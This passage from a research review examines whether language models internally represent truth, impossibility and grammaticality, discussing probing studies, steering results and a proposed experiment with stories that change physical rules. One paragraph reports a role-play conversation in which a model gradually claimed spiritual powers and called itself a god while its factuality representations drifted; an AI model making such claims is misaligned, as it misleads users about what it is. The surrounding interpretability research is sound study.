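This is good evidence that the models don't treat every statement that isn't true as false. It is weaker evidence of a signal for nonsense, because a probe could identify all the *neither* statements by their unfamiliar names. Transfer from cities to medicines doesn't rule this out, since the medicines have invented names too. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe the invented names as substitutes for facts a model couldn't have learned, and say that they need further validation. The inconceivable sentences of Hu and colleagues, such as one about chilling a drink using yesterday,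 use familiar words, so unfamiliar words can't explain what is wrong with them. Someone could apply the *neither* probe to these sentences. If it accepted them, the third signal would cover more than unfamiliarity.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that truth and falsehood are not encoded as opposites. The directions from their best probe had an effective rank of 1.93, where 1 would mean a single axis and 2 two perpendicular ones. But adding a third class can produce this result even when truth and falsehood lie on a single axis. If true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and *neither* statements at (0, 2), the average of the false and *neither* positions is (−0.5, 1). The direction from that average to the true statements is (1.5, −1), and the corresponding direction for false statements is (−1.5, −1). Their cosine is −0.38, far from the −1 of exact opposites, because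 both directions point away from the *neither* statements. The actual probes are more complex than differences between averages, but a third class could tilt them in the same way.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether the truth direction affects what the models predict. Adding it to activations just before the end of a statement changed the probability of the correct ending differently from that of a random ending of the same length. The effect was almost three times as large as with a direction computed as a simple difference between averages (0.439 against 0.155 on a standardised scale). They ran this test only on truth directions, so it doesn't show that the models use the third signal.

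### Ordinary falsehoods and impossible ones

None of this separates the impossible from the merely false. Lee's 85-prompt experiment on contradictions and paradoxes can't either, because it had no category for statements that are false but possible and so didn't require its probe to distinguish the two.

A fair comparison needs impossible statements and ordinary falsehoods with the same topic and nearly the same words:

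| | "is rich" | "is married" |
|---|---|---|
| "Some bachelor…" | true, could have been false | impossible |
| "No bachelor…" | false, could have been true | necessary |

A truth direction should separate the true statements "Some bachelor is rich" and "No bachelor is married" from the false statements "No bachelor is rich" and "Some bachelor is married". An impossibility direction should separate the two false statements from each other, because only "Some bachelor is married" is impossible. If it also gave a high score to "No bachelor is married", which is necessarily true, it would be tracking something else, perhaps whether a sentence mentions both bachelors and marriage.

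A model might still pass by adding up a cue from "some" and a cue from "married". Replacing "bachelor" with "husband" guards against this, because "Some husband is married" is true if there are any husbands, and "No husband is married" is then false by the meaning of "husband". A signal that still picked out the impossible statement could not depend on "some" or "married" alone. These statements concern meaning, so a positive result would show that the model separates impossibility from falsehood for one kind of impossibility. The statements about fire and snow would need another experiment.

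### Likelihood, imagination and sense

The best evidence on the impossible events themselves comes from an exploratory study in which Lepori and colleagues correlated sentences' scores along each of three modal difference vectors with people's ratings of the sentences. They used the likelihood ratings for Hu and colleagues' items and ratings of 2,000 short, varied sentences from Tuckute and colleagues (2024). People had rated these 2,000 sentences on seven-point scales for how easy each was to visualise, how much sense it made, how grammatical it was, and how much it made them think of physical objects or of places.

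| Vector | Main correlations |
|---|---|
| Probable–improbable | event likelihood |
| Improbable–impossible | event likelihood, ease of visualising, sense, grammaticality |
| Impossible–inconceivable | ease of visualising, physical objects, places |

The vector in the middle row, which separates snow from fire, is the hardest to interpret. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that its scattered correlations make it unclear what distinguishes possible events from impossible ones. These correlations look like what a general signal for oddness would produce, since odd sentences tend to describe unlikely events, make little sense and be hard to picture.

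However, the four correlations may not reflect four separate influences. Sentences that make no sense are hard to visualise, and people may also rate them as less grammatical, so a vector that tracked only sense would correlate with the other ratings too. A regression on all the ratings, fitted to a single set of sentences, could show which ratings still matter with the others held constant.

Lepori and colleagues also report only the absolute size of the correlations, averaged over models. The average would therefore look the same whether high scores on a vector went with vivid sentences in every model, or with vivid sentences in some models and obscure ones in others. The 2,000 sentences were not chosen to contrast improbable events with impossible ones, so a vector's scores might correlate with grammaticality across this varied collection even though grammaticality doesn't explain why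 they differ between the fire and snow sentences, which are both grammatical.

The impossible–inconceivable vector is easier to interpret. Lepori and colleagues think its correlations suggest that people may separate the impossible from the inconceivable by whether they can imagine the event. Psychologists have studied how people use imagination to tell possible events from impossible ones, but apparently not for this distinction. Hume and other philosophers have long connected what we can conceive with what is possible. But the correlations with physical objects and places also fit a simpler explanation, that the vector mainly reflects concreteness.

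The three vectors seem to carry somewhat different information, since all three were needed to predict how people sort sentences into the four categories. The probable–improbable vector mattered most for predicting how divided people were. The need for all three vectors doesn't settle how many scales of oddness there are. If there were only one, a single vector might be expected to suffice, but three noisy measurements of one scale are also better than two.

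Measuring the angles between the vectors would be more direct, but Lepori and colleagues choose a separate layer for each contrast, and a cosine between directions from different layers has no clear meaning. Even at one layer, if the probable–improbable and improbable–impossible contrasts both run from the more ordinary category to the stranger one, the average activation for improbable sentences enters them with opposite signs. Noise alone would then produce a cosine of about −0.5, which could make one scale look like two. Using different improbable sentences for each contrast would avoid this.

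### Bad grammar

If models had just one signal for oddness, it should respond to bad grammar as well as to strange events. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) tested this in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Li and Kim computed grammaticality directions by subtracting the average activation for ungrammatical sentences, such as "These dogs likes to jump", from the average for grammatical ones.

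These directions generalised across many grammatical rules, especially in larger models. Li and Kim counted a probe as successful on a dataset if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points. Probes trained on one kind of grammatical error and tested on others succeeded 55.9 per cent of the time. Li and Kim then tested grammaticality probes on 26 datasets about other properties, including the plausibility and conceivability of events from *Shades of Zero*, the truth of statements from Marks and Tegmark, and ease of visualising. The success rate fell to 11.2 per cent. Probes trained on these other properties and tested on grammaticality succeeded 11.5 per cent of the time.

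Most of the successes were in a few of the 26 datasets. The average could hide strong transfer between grammar and, say, conceivability, so we can't tell from it how close bad grammar is to impossibility in particular.

Li and Kim also tested whether the probes were responding to rare text. They trained some probes on unusually improbable grammatical sentences and unusually probable ungrammatical ones. This would have reversed what the probes learned if they had relied on string probability, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model.

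Another experiment used sentences in which a verb has the wrong kind of argument, which the four-category scheme would call inconceivable. Probes trained to detect grammatical errors in plausible sentences were on average only 1.06 points less accurate on these. Chomsky put selectional restrictions into the grammar, but the models seem to detect a wrong verb ending even when the sentence is already nonsense. Li and Kim expected a general oddness signal to fail here, because all the sentences are odd. But it might still work if a grammatical error makes a nonsensical sentence odder and the probe's cut-off suits nonsensical sentences.

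Their last test avoids this problem by removing what the directions share. If θ is the grammaticality direction and φ the direction for another property, they use

$$\theta_\phi = \theta-\frac{\theta\cdot\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi$$

which is perpendicular to φ. They removed either the average direction for all 26 datasets or the one most similar to θ, and the probes worked about as well as before. When they removed an average of other *grammaticality* directions instead, the probes could no longer tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Li and Kim conclude that the original probes picked up a little general acceptability but mostly grammaticality.

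This counts against a single signal for everything odd, and makes it unlikely that the improbable–impossible vector is just a grammaticality direction. The surface account is compatible with both points. A model could have one signal for grammatical errors and another for words that don't belong together. "Dogs" and "likes" are related enough in topic that they needn't trigger the second signal, which could still respond to "snow", "fire" and "yesterday" alike.

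The same subtraction would help test whether impossibility is encoded separately. In the imaginary models above, the impossible statement differs from the true one by (2, 0) in Model A and (1, 1) in Model B. Removing the falsehood direction leaves nothing in Model A and (0, 1) in Model B, which still separates the contradiction from the ordinary falsehood. Researchers could likewise remove directions for likelihood, sense and word association from the improbable–impossible vector, then check whether it still ranks fire above snow. They would need to use the layer where the vector works best, whereas Li and Kim took all their activations from the final layer.

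## Tests that tell the three accounts apart

Removing a direction for word association from the improbable–impossible vector removes only the associations that the researcher measured. If the vector still ranked fire above snow, a defender of the surface account could reply that the measure was too crude. Finding sentences for which the accounts predict different results is more informative.

### Where the predictions differ

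In this table, the signal is a sentence's score along a modal difference vector, and a higher score means the event looks more impossible.

| Test | Surface account | Logical-form account | World-knowledge account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the words: "The laptop bought the teacher" | signal stays the same | signal rises only if types count as form | signal rises |
| Make the impossible ending fit the topic better than the improbable one | signal is higher for the improbable ending | no prediction for laws of nature | signal is higher for the impossible ending |
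| Apply a vector to another kind of impossibility | works wherever words fit badly together | works between contradictions only | works between physical and biological laws, but not for contradictions |
| Define invented words: "A dax is a burning coal and a wug is an ice cube" | same signal for chilling a drink using a dax or a wug | same signal, unless the definition itself contradicts the sentence | higher signal for the dax |
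| Change the rules: "In this story, fire cools things and snow heats them" | signal stays with the words | signal changes if the sentence contradicts the stated rule | signal changes if the model can suspend what it knows |
| Remove the signal | model responds less to whether words go together | model gets worse at noticing contradictions | model gets worse at judging what can happen |

The vectors that Lepori and colleagues found in larger models passed the tests with reordered words and misleading relatedness, but only on inconceivable sentences. To test the improbable–impossible vector, researchers would need pairs such as "Someone boiled an egg using a geyser" and "Someone boiled an egg using a refrigerator". Only the geyser would work, but eggs and refrigerators are related because both belong in a kitchen. "Boiled" may be more closely related to "geyser", so researchers would have to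 measure relatedness for the whole sentence before using a pair like this.

The vectors also carried over from physical to biological impossibility, but the endings fit badly in both kinds of sentence, so this doesn't decide between the accounts. Contradictions would be a better test. If a vector made from sentences about fires and freezers ranked "The dax is a fep and is not a fep" above "The dax is a fep and is not a wug", neither bad fit nor knowledge of heat would easily explain it. That would suggest the model has a more general signal for impossibility than any one of the three accounts predicts.

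Invented words let the experimenter control how much a definition states. "A dax is a burning coal" doesn't mention cooling, so concluding that a dax can't chill a drink requires knowledge about coals. "A dax never makes anything colder" supplies the missing fact, and the remaining inference is close to pure logic. A signal that appeared only with the more explicit definition would favour the logical-form account.

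If a story changes the rules and the signal follows them, that counts against fixed word associations. An unchanged signal doesn't count in their favour, because the signal could also stay unchanged in a model with excellent knowledge of the world. The impossible category is defined by the laws of our world, where fire still can't chill a drink, whatever happens in the story.

### The peanut in love

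Experiments that change the context began with people. In 2006, Nieuwland and van Berkum had Dutch speakers follow a story about a peanut that sings and dances because it has met a girl. They measured the N400, a brain response that is larger when a word is harder to process in its context. After the story, "The peanut was in love" produced a smaller response than "The peanut was salted". The usual explanation was that people had built a mental model of the story in which the peanut was alive.

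In *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023) tested whether systems trained only on text would behave the same way. They gave six Dutch language models the 60 original stories and measured the surprisal of each ending with and without the story. Without the story, every model assigned higher surprisal to "in love" than to "salted". With the story, the difference disappeared in four models and reversed in the other two.

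They then ran the same test with static word vectors, comparing each ending with the average of the words before it. The difference between the endings shrank with all three sets of vectors and reversed with two. These averages don't record who did what in the story, but they still reproduced the human result, because "singing", "crazy" and "cute" are closer to "in love" than to "salted". The reversal is therefore weak evidence that a model, or even a person, has represented the peanut as alive.

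In *When Language Models Fall in Love*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023) tried to separate these explanations by testing ten English models of up to 30 billion parameters. In one set of stories, a nurse comforts either a sailor or an oar after a boating accident. The models gave the oar a much lower probability than the sailor at the first mention, but the gap narrowed sharply by the third. It remained statistically significant in most models and disappeared only in the largest ones. Repetition could explain the narrowing, since language models have mechanisms for copying words that have already appeared.

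Another set of stories avoided repetition by ending with an adjective. After a story about a diamond that likes eating erasers, the larger models gave "foolish" a higher probability than "valuable" in over 90 per cent of cases. But the story again contains many words that suggest a silly person.

Hanna and colleagues therefore reduced the context to one verb, as in "The chair spoke and began to". They compared the model's next-word probabilities, O, with its probabilities A after a sentence about a human, such as "The woman began to". The difference between the two sets of probabilities is

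$$D_{KL}(A\parallel O)=\sum_w A(w)\log\frac{A(w)}{O(w)}$$

which is zero when they are identical. Adding "spoke" brought the predictions for the chair closer to those for a human in every model. In one model, a kilt that "commented" was likely to "walk" or "laugh" next. The effect was uneven, however. A telephone that "sighed" was still most likely to "ring".

One verb gives a model far fewer cues than a story does, but a model could still predict "laugh" from "spoke" without using the chair, because people who speak often go on to laugh. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't show how the models reach their predictions. These stories also concern animacy, so their odd sentences would count as inconceivable in the four-category scheme. The stories don't show whether a story can change how a model treats a broken law of nature.

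### Changing the rule but keeping the words

A cue-based explanation works for the peanut because the story changes the vocabulary along with the facts. Suppose that an ending e has the static vector v(e) and that the context contains the words w₁ to wₘ. The cue that explained the reversal is

$$c(e)=\cos\left(v(e),\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}v(w_i)\right)$$

The sum doesn't depend on word order, so c(e) is the same in two contexts that state opposite rules in exactly the same words, such as "Fire cools things and snow heats them" and "Fire heats things and snow cools them". A signal that ranks fire above snow after one context and below it after the other can't come from this cue.

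A defender of the surface account could make the cue more sensitive to position. In the first context, a model might link "fire" to "cools" because the words are adjacent. Rewording the rule can make this cue favour the wrong answer. In "Fire does not heat things, it cools them", the main verb nearest to "fire" is "heat", which is negated.

If the signal still followed the rule, the surface account would have to include an association that depends on negation and on which property belongs to which thing. That association would depend on what the sentence says, as the signal does under the representational accounts.

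No one appears to have published a direct test of the modal difference vectors with rules of this kind. Lee proposes a similar experiment as a next step for research on contradictions, using artificial worlds whose rules are in the prompt.

### Opposite day

The closest later work concerns truth. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction for factuality keeps its meaning when the context changes. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each with both possible answers, and trained a classifier on the activations at "Yes" and "No". To summarise how well the direction φ separated true answers a⁺ from false answers a⁻ they used a margin:

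$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\right]$$

A negative margin means that false answers look more factual than true ones.

They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of questions with false answers. The margin for new science questions became negative. The questions and answers hadn't changed, so fixed associations between their words can't explain the reversal. Links to the two examples can't easily explain it either, since the examples concerned only American companies and the sizes of the Earth and the sun.

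But the direction may never have represented factuality. The model normally gives true answers, so a direction that tracked the *expected* answer would look like a truth direction until the opposite-day prompt made the expected answer false. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new classifier on questions with and without that prompt, which required a direction that tracked factuality in both cases.

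Even this direction changed during role-play. In one conversation, a model gradually claimed spiritual powers and called itself a god. By the end, false answers about chakras scored as more factual than true ones, while scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. In another, the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, and the scores went back and forth as it switched roles.

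Stories had much less effect. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the representations, and a story about a language model becoming conscious changed them only somewhat more. This may be the correct response, since a question that a user asks after the story ends is arguably about the real world again. To test whether a signal follows the rules of a story, researchers should measure it on a sentence that belongs to the story.

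The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and slight in the 4-billion-parameter version. Most of the models in which Lepori and colleagues found their vectors are smaller than 12 billion parameters, so if those models fail to follow stated rules, larger ones might still follow them.

The opposite-day result also suggests a confound for impossibility. In a story where fire cools things, chilling a drink with fire is possible, and the reader also comes to expect it. A character who always lies would separate possibility from expectedness. If he says "I chilled a drink using fire", a signal for impossibility should stay high because the event is still impossible, while a signal for unexpected sentences should fall because the claim is in character.

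*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) retrains truth probes with fictional statements labeled as true, to measure how stable the model's other truth judgments are. This changes the probe's labels but not the statements or their context, so it doesn't test whether the model adjusts to the rules of a story.

### What a probe can learn by itself

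A probe can find a pattern that the model never uses, and a probe with enough inputs can fit even meaningless labels. Lee's probe had 2,560 numbers for each of 85 prompts. A linear classifier with that many weights can nearly always fit 85 points perfectly, whatever their labels, so only its accuracy on new prompts is evidence that it found a real pattern.

Averaging differences, as Lepori and colleagues do, seems safer because it involves no training. But it has the same weakness. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i. If the vector comes from n pairs that include this one, then

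$$d_i\cdot\bar v=\frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert d_i\rVert^2+\sum_{j\neq i}d_i\cdot d_j\right)$$

The first term is always positive, because it is the pair's overlap with itself. If a coin toss decided which sentence in each pair to call impossible, the other terms would be positive or negative at random, and with 70 pairs spread over thousands of dimensions they would usually be too small to outweigh the first. The vector would then match the labels for almost every pair, even though the labels were random. Leaving the pair out of the average removes the first term, which is why the cross-validation and the new datasets matter.

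Even on held-out data, a probe can score well by learning a pattern that is real but irrelevant. *Control tasks*, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, measure this. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, keeps it the same wherever the word occurs, and trains a probe to predict it. Success shows that the probe can memorise the label for each word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

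For impossibility, one could divide the ending words into two arbitrary groups, compute a vector from some sentences and test it on others with the same endings. If this vector separated the arbitrary groups as well as the impossibility vector separates impossible from improbable endings, success on familiar endings would be weak evidence that the impossibility vector represents impossibility. This objection applies less to the transfer to biological impossibility, because those sentences differ from the ones used to compute the vector.

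Rewording provides another test. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rewords true and false statements without changing their meaning and tests whether probes still separate them as the wording becomes less like ordinary training text. It concludes that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance to such text. An impossibility signal should be tested the same way, because a rewording such as "By means of fire, a person lowered a beverage's temperature" leaves the event just as impossible.

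### Whether the model uses the signal

To find out whether a model uses information, researchers have to change the information and see how the model's behaviour changes. This test can mislead if they search for the change with the largest effect. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, discuss distributed alignment search, a popular method that trains a direction to produce a chosen effect on the output. Earlier researchers found that it could do so even in models with random weights, which have learned nothing, so the method had partly created the mechanism it was supposed to discover.

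This criticism applies less to the modal difference vectors, because nobody optimised them to change the output. Rozner and Shain cite a comparison in which simple differences between means were, on average, more selective than distributed alignment search. The comparison adjusted for how well each method could do with irrelevant labels.

Their own alternative is to train a model briefly on a single altered example and see where else the change appears, rather than look for a direction. For instance, they teach it to write "glam" instead of "duck" in "A duck quacks", then test whether "glam" also replaces "duck" in other sentences about the bird, or in sentences about ducking. If the change spreads mainly within one sense, the model must treat the senses differently.

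Another experiment removed the ending "-er" from a word and measured how far the change spread to other words. In RoBERTa-large, the spread distinguished comparatives like "taller" from agent nouns like "teacher" with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The same network scored 0.52 before training, so the method found little structure where none had been learned.

The word "impossible" would suit this kind of test. Researchers could teach a model to write "glam" instead of "impossible" after the claim that someone chilled a drink using fire, then check whether "glam" spread more to claims about people born with wings or to claims that an object is both red and not red. Equal spread would suggest that the model uses "impossible" similarly for broken laws of nature and contradictions. Greater spread to the claims about wings would suggest that it distinguishes between them, provided both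 sets of claims were equally similar to the training claim in wording and topic.

### The steering results

Lepori and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 30 sentence beginnings they had made up, such as "Someone measured the furniture using a". For each beginning, they took the model's five most likely next tokens and had the model generate four more tokens after each. They did this once without steering and once while adding a modal difference vector, multiplied by five, to the activations at every position in the chosen layer.

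The unsteered model assigned lower probabilities to the first five tokens as the steering vector went from improbable to inconceivable. We would expect this order if the steering worked, but differences in vector length may explain it more simply. Inconceivable sentences probably differ more from probable ones than improbable sentences do, so the inconceivable vector is probably longer. Lepori and colleagues multiplied each vector by the same number and don't describe making them equally long. The inconceivable vector may therefore have changed the activations more, and a larger change in almost any direction can make a model's output less probable under the unsteered model.

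Surprisal is also an odd measure of success here. The study's main argument is that a sentence's probability is a poor guide to its modal category, and surprisal is only another way of stating that probability. Garbled text also has high surprisal. With the inconceivable vector, one of the ways Gemma produced to measure furniture was a string of broken formatting code.

The examples themselves are mixed:

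| Beginning | Model and vector | Some continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Someone fixed the car with a | Gemma, improbable | piece of wood, rubber band, sledgehammer |
| Someone fixed the car with a | Gemma, impossible | laser, 3D printer, broken mirror |
| Someone fixed the car with a | Gemma, inconceivable | team, smile, great team |
| Someone measured the furniture using a | Gemma, impossible | laser, telescope, camera |
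| Someone hit the ball with a | Llama, inconceivable | hammer, bat, club |

The improbable continuations for the car are about right. But a 3D printer could make a part for a car, people measure furniture with lasers, and a bat is an ordinary thing to hit a ball with. Few of the "impossible" continuations clearly break a law of nature.

The inconceivable continuations also repeat the same nouns. "Team" appears in Gemma's answers about the furniture, the car and feeding a child, and "smile" appears in two of the three. A vector that only made a few such nouns more likely, whatever the sentence, would produce this pattern. Similarly, Yuan and Vlachos found that, with contradictions, their steering vector worked by making one label more likely.

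Several comparisons could test these explanations. Random vectors of the same length, which Lepori and colleagues used only when classifying sentences, would show how much surprisal comes from adding a vector of that length in any direction. A vector made from the difference between abstract and concrete nouns, also of that length, would show whether producing words like "smile" requires any signal for the inconceivable. People could then sort the continuations into the four categories without knowing which vector produced them.

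A result that holds for isolated sentences might not hold in a longer text. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering could have opposite effects at different points in the same conversation.

### A complete experiment

An experiment that combines changed rules with removal of the signal could test all three accounts on the same materials. It would start with the improbable–impossible vector derived from Hu and colleagues' items. The researchers would fix the vector and its layer before testing any stories, so that neither could be fitted to them. They would use models of several sizes, including some with well over 13 billion parameters.

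**Stimuli.** The researchers would write perhaps 60 sets of sentences about pairs of things with opposite properties, such as fire and snow, or lead and cork. Each set would have two target sentences, here "Someone chilled a drink using fire" and "Someone chilled a drink using snow". One of these openings would come before them:

- ordinary rule: "In this story, fire does not cool things, it heats them, and snow does not heat things, it cools them";
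- reversed rule: "In this story, fire does not heat things, it cools them, and snow does not cool things, it heats them";
- exchanged temperatures: "In this story, fire and snow have exchanged temperatures";
- exchanged colours: "In this story, fire and snow have exchanged colours".

The ordinary and reversed rules contain the same words, and in both, the first verb after "fire" is the misleading one. The last two openings do not mention heating or cooling. To predict what exchanging temperatures does to a drink, the model has to use information about how hot fire and snow normally are, whereas exchanging colours should make no difference.

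**Measurement.** Let Δₒ be the score of the fire sentence minus the score of the snow sentence after the ordinary rule, and Δᵣ the same difference after the reversed rule. Then

$$F=\frac{\Delta_o+\Delta_r}{2},\qquad R=\frac{\Delta_o-\Delta_r}{2}$$

F is the part of the signal that stays with the words "fire" and "snow", and R is the part that follows the rule. Three imaginary models show how this works:

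| Model | Ordinary rule: fire, snow | Reversed rule: fire, snow | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rule | 8, 3 | 8, 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Follows the rule | 8, 3 | 3, 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Does some of both | 8, 3 | 6, 5 | 3 | 2 |

The same calculation works for the other two openings if exchanged colours replace the ordinary rule and exchanged temperatures replace the reversed one.

**Controls.** The researchers would also ask the model whether fire could chill a drink in each story. If it answered wrongly, an R of zero might only mean that it hadn't understood the rule. The lying character would test whether the signal tracks expectation, and rewordings of the targets would test whether it persists when the vocabulary changes. Pairs like the geyser and the refrigerator, presented without a story, would test whether the signal tracks relatedness or possibility. To test the logical-form account,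 the researchers would add contradictions and consistent sentences in invented words, such as the ones about the dax.

**Intervention.** The last step would remove the signal and see what the model can no longer do. If h is an activation, μ the average activation and v̂ the vector scaled to length one, the researchers would replace h with

$$h'=h-\big((h-\mu)\cdot\hat v\big)\,\hat v$$

This removal gives every sentence the same average score along the vector and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Researchers would apply it from the full stop onwards, since the vector comes from that position. They would then add "That was" to the text and compare the probabilities of "impossible" and "unusual" as the next word. Before the removal, the probability of "impossible" relative to "unusual" should be higher after the fire sentence than after the snow sentence. If the model uses the signal,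 removing it should reduce this difference.

Removing a direction along which the activations vary as much as they do along v̂ would be a fairer control than removing a random one. Activations vary little along most directions, so removing a random direction would hardly affect the model. The researchers would also check that the model could still write grammatical sentences and recall ordinary facts.

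**Results that would count against each account.** An R well above zero would count against the surface account, because the words are the same under both rules and the nearest verb suggests the wrong answer. It wouldn't distinguish between the representational accounts, since a model could get the answer by detecting that the sentence contradicts the stated rule. Exchanging temperatures is a better test for that. If the signal reversed when fire and snow exchanged temperatures but not when they exchanged colours, logical form would not be enough to explain it, and the model would have to be combining the rule with stored information about fire and snow.

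The logical-form account would also lose support if the signal were no higher for the contradictions than for the consistent sentences, and if removing it left the model just as good at detecting contradictions. The opposite results would count against the view that the signal depends only on world knowledge, because there is no world knowledge about daxes.

The strongest evidence against the world-knowledge account would be a higher signal for the geyser than for the refrigerator, repeated across many such pairs. The signal would then be tracking the topic rather than the facts. If R were zero but the signal got these pairs right, the weaker version of the account could still be true. The model would have stored what fire and refrigerators do in our world, and its signal would reflect those facts even in a story with different laws.

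If removing the signal changed nothing, that would be evidence against the claim that the model uses it, but not against any account of what the signal encodes. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because a model may keep the same information in several places. The researchers could test for this by computing a new vector after the removal and checking whether it still separates fire from snow at later layers.
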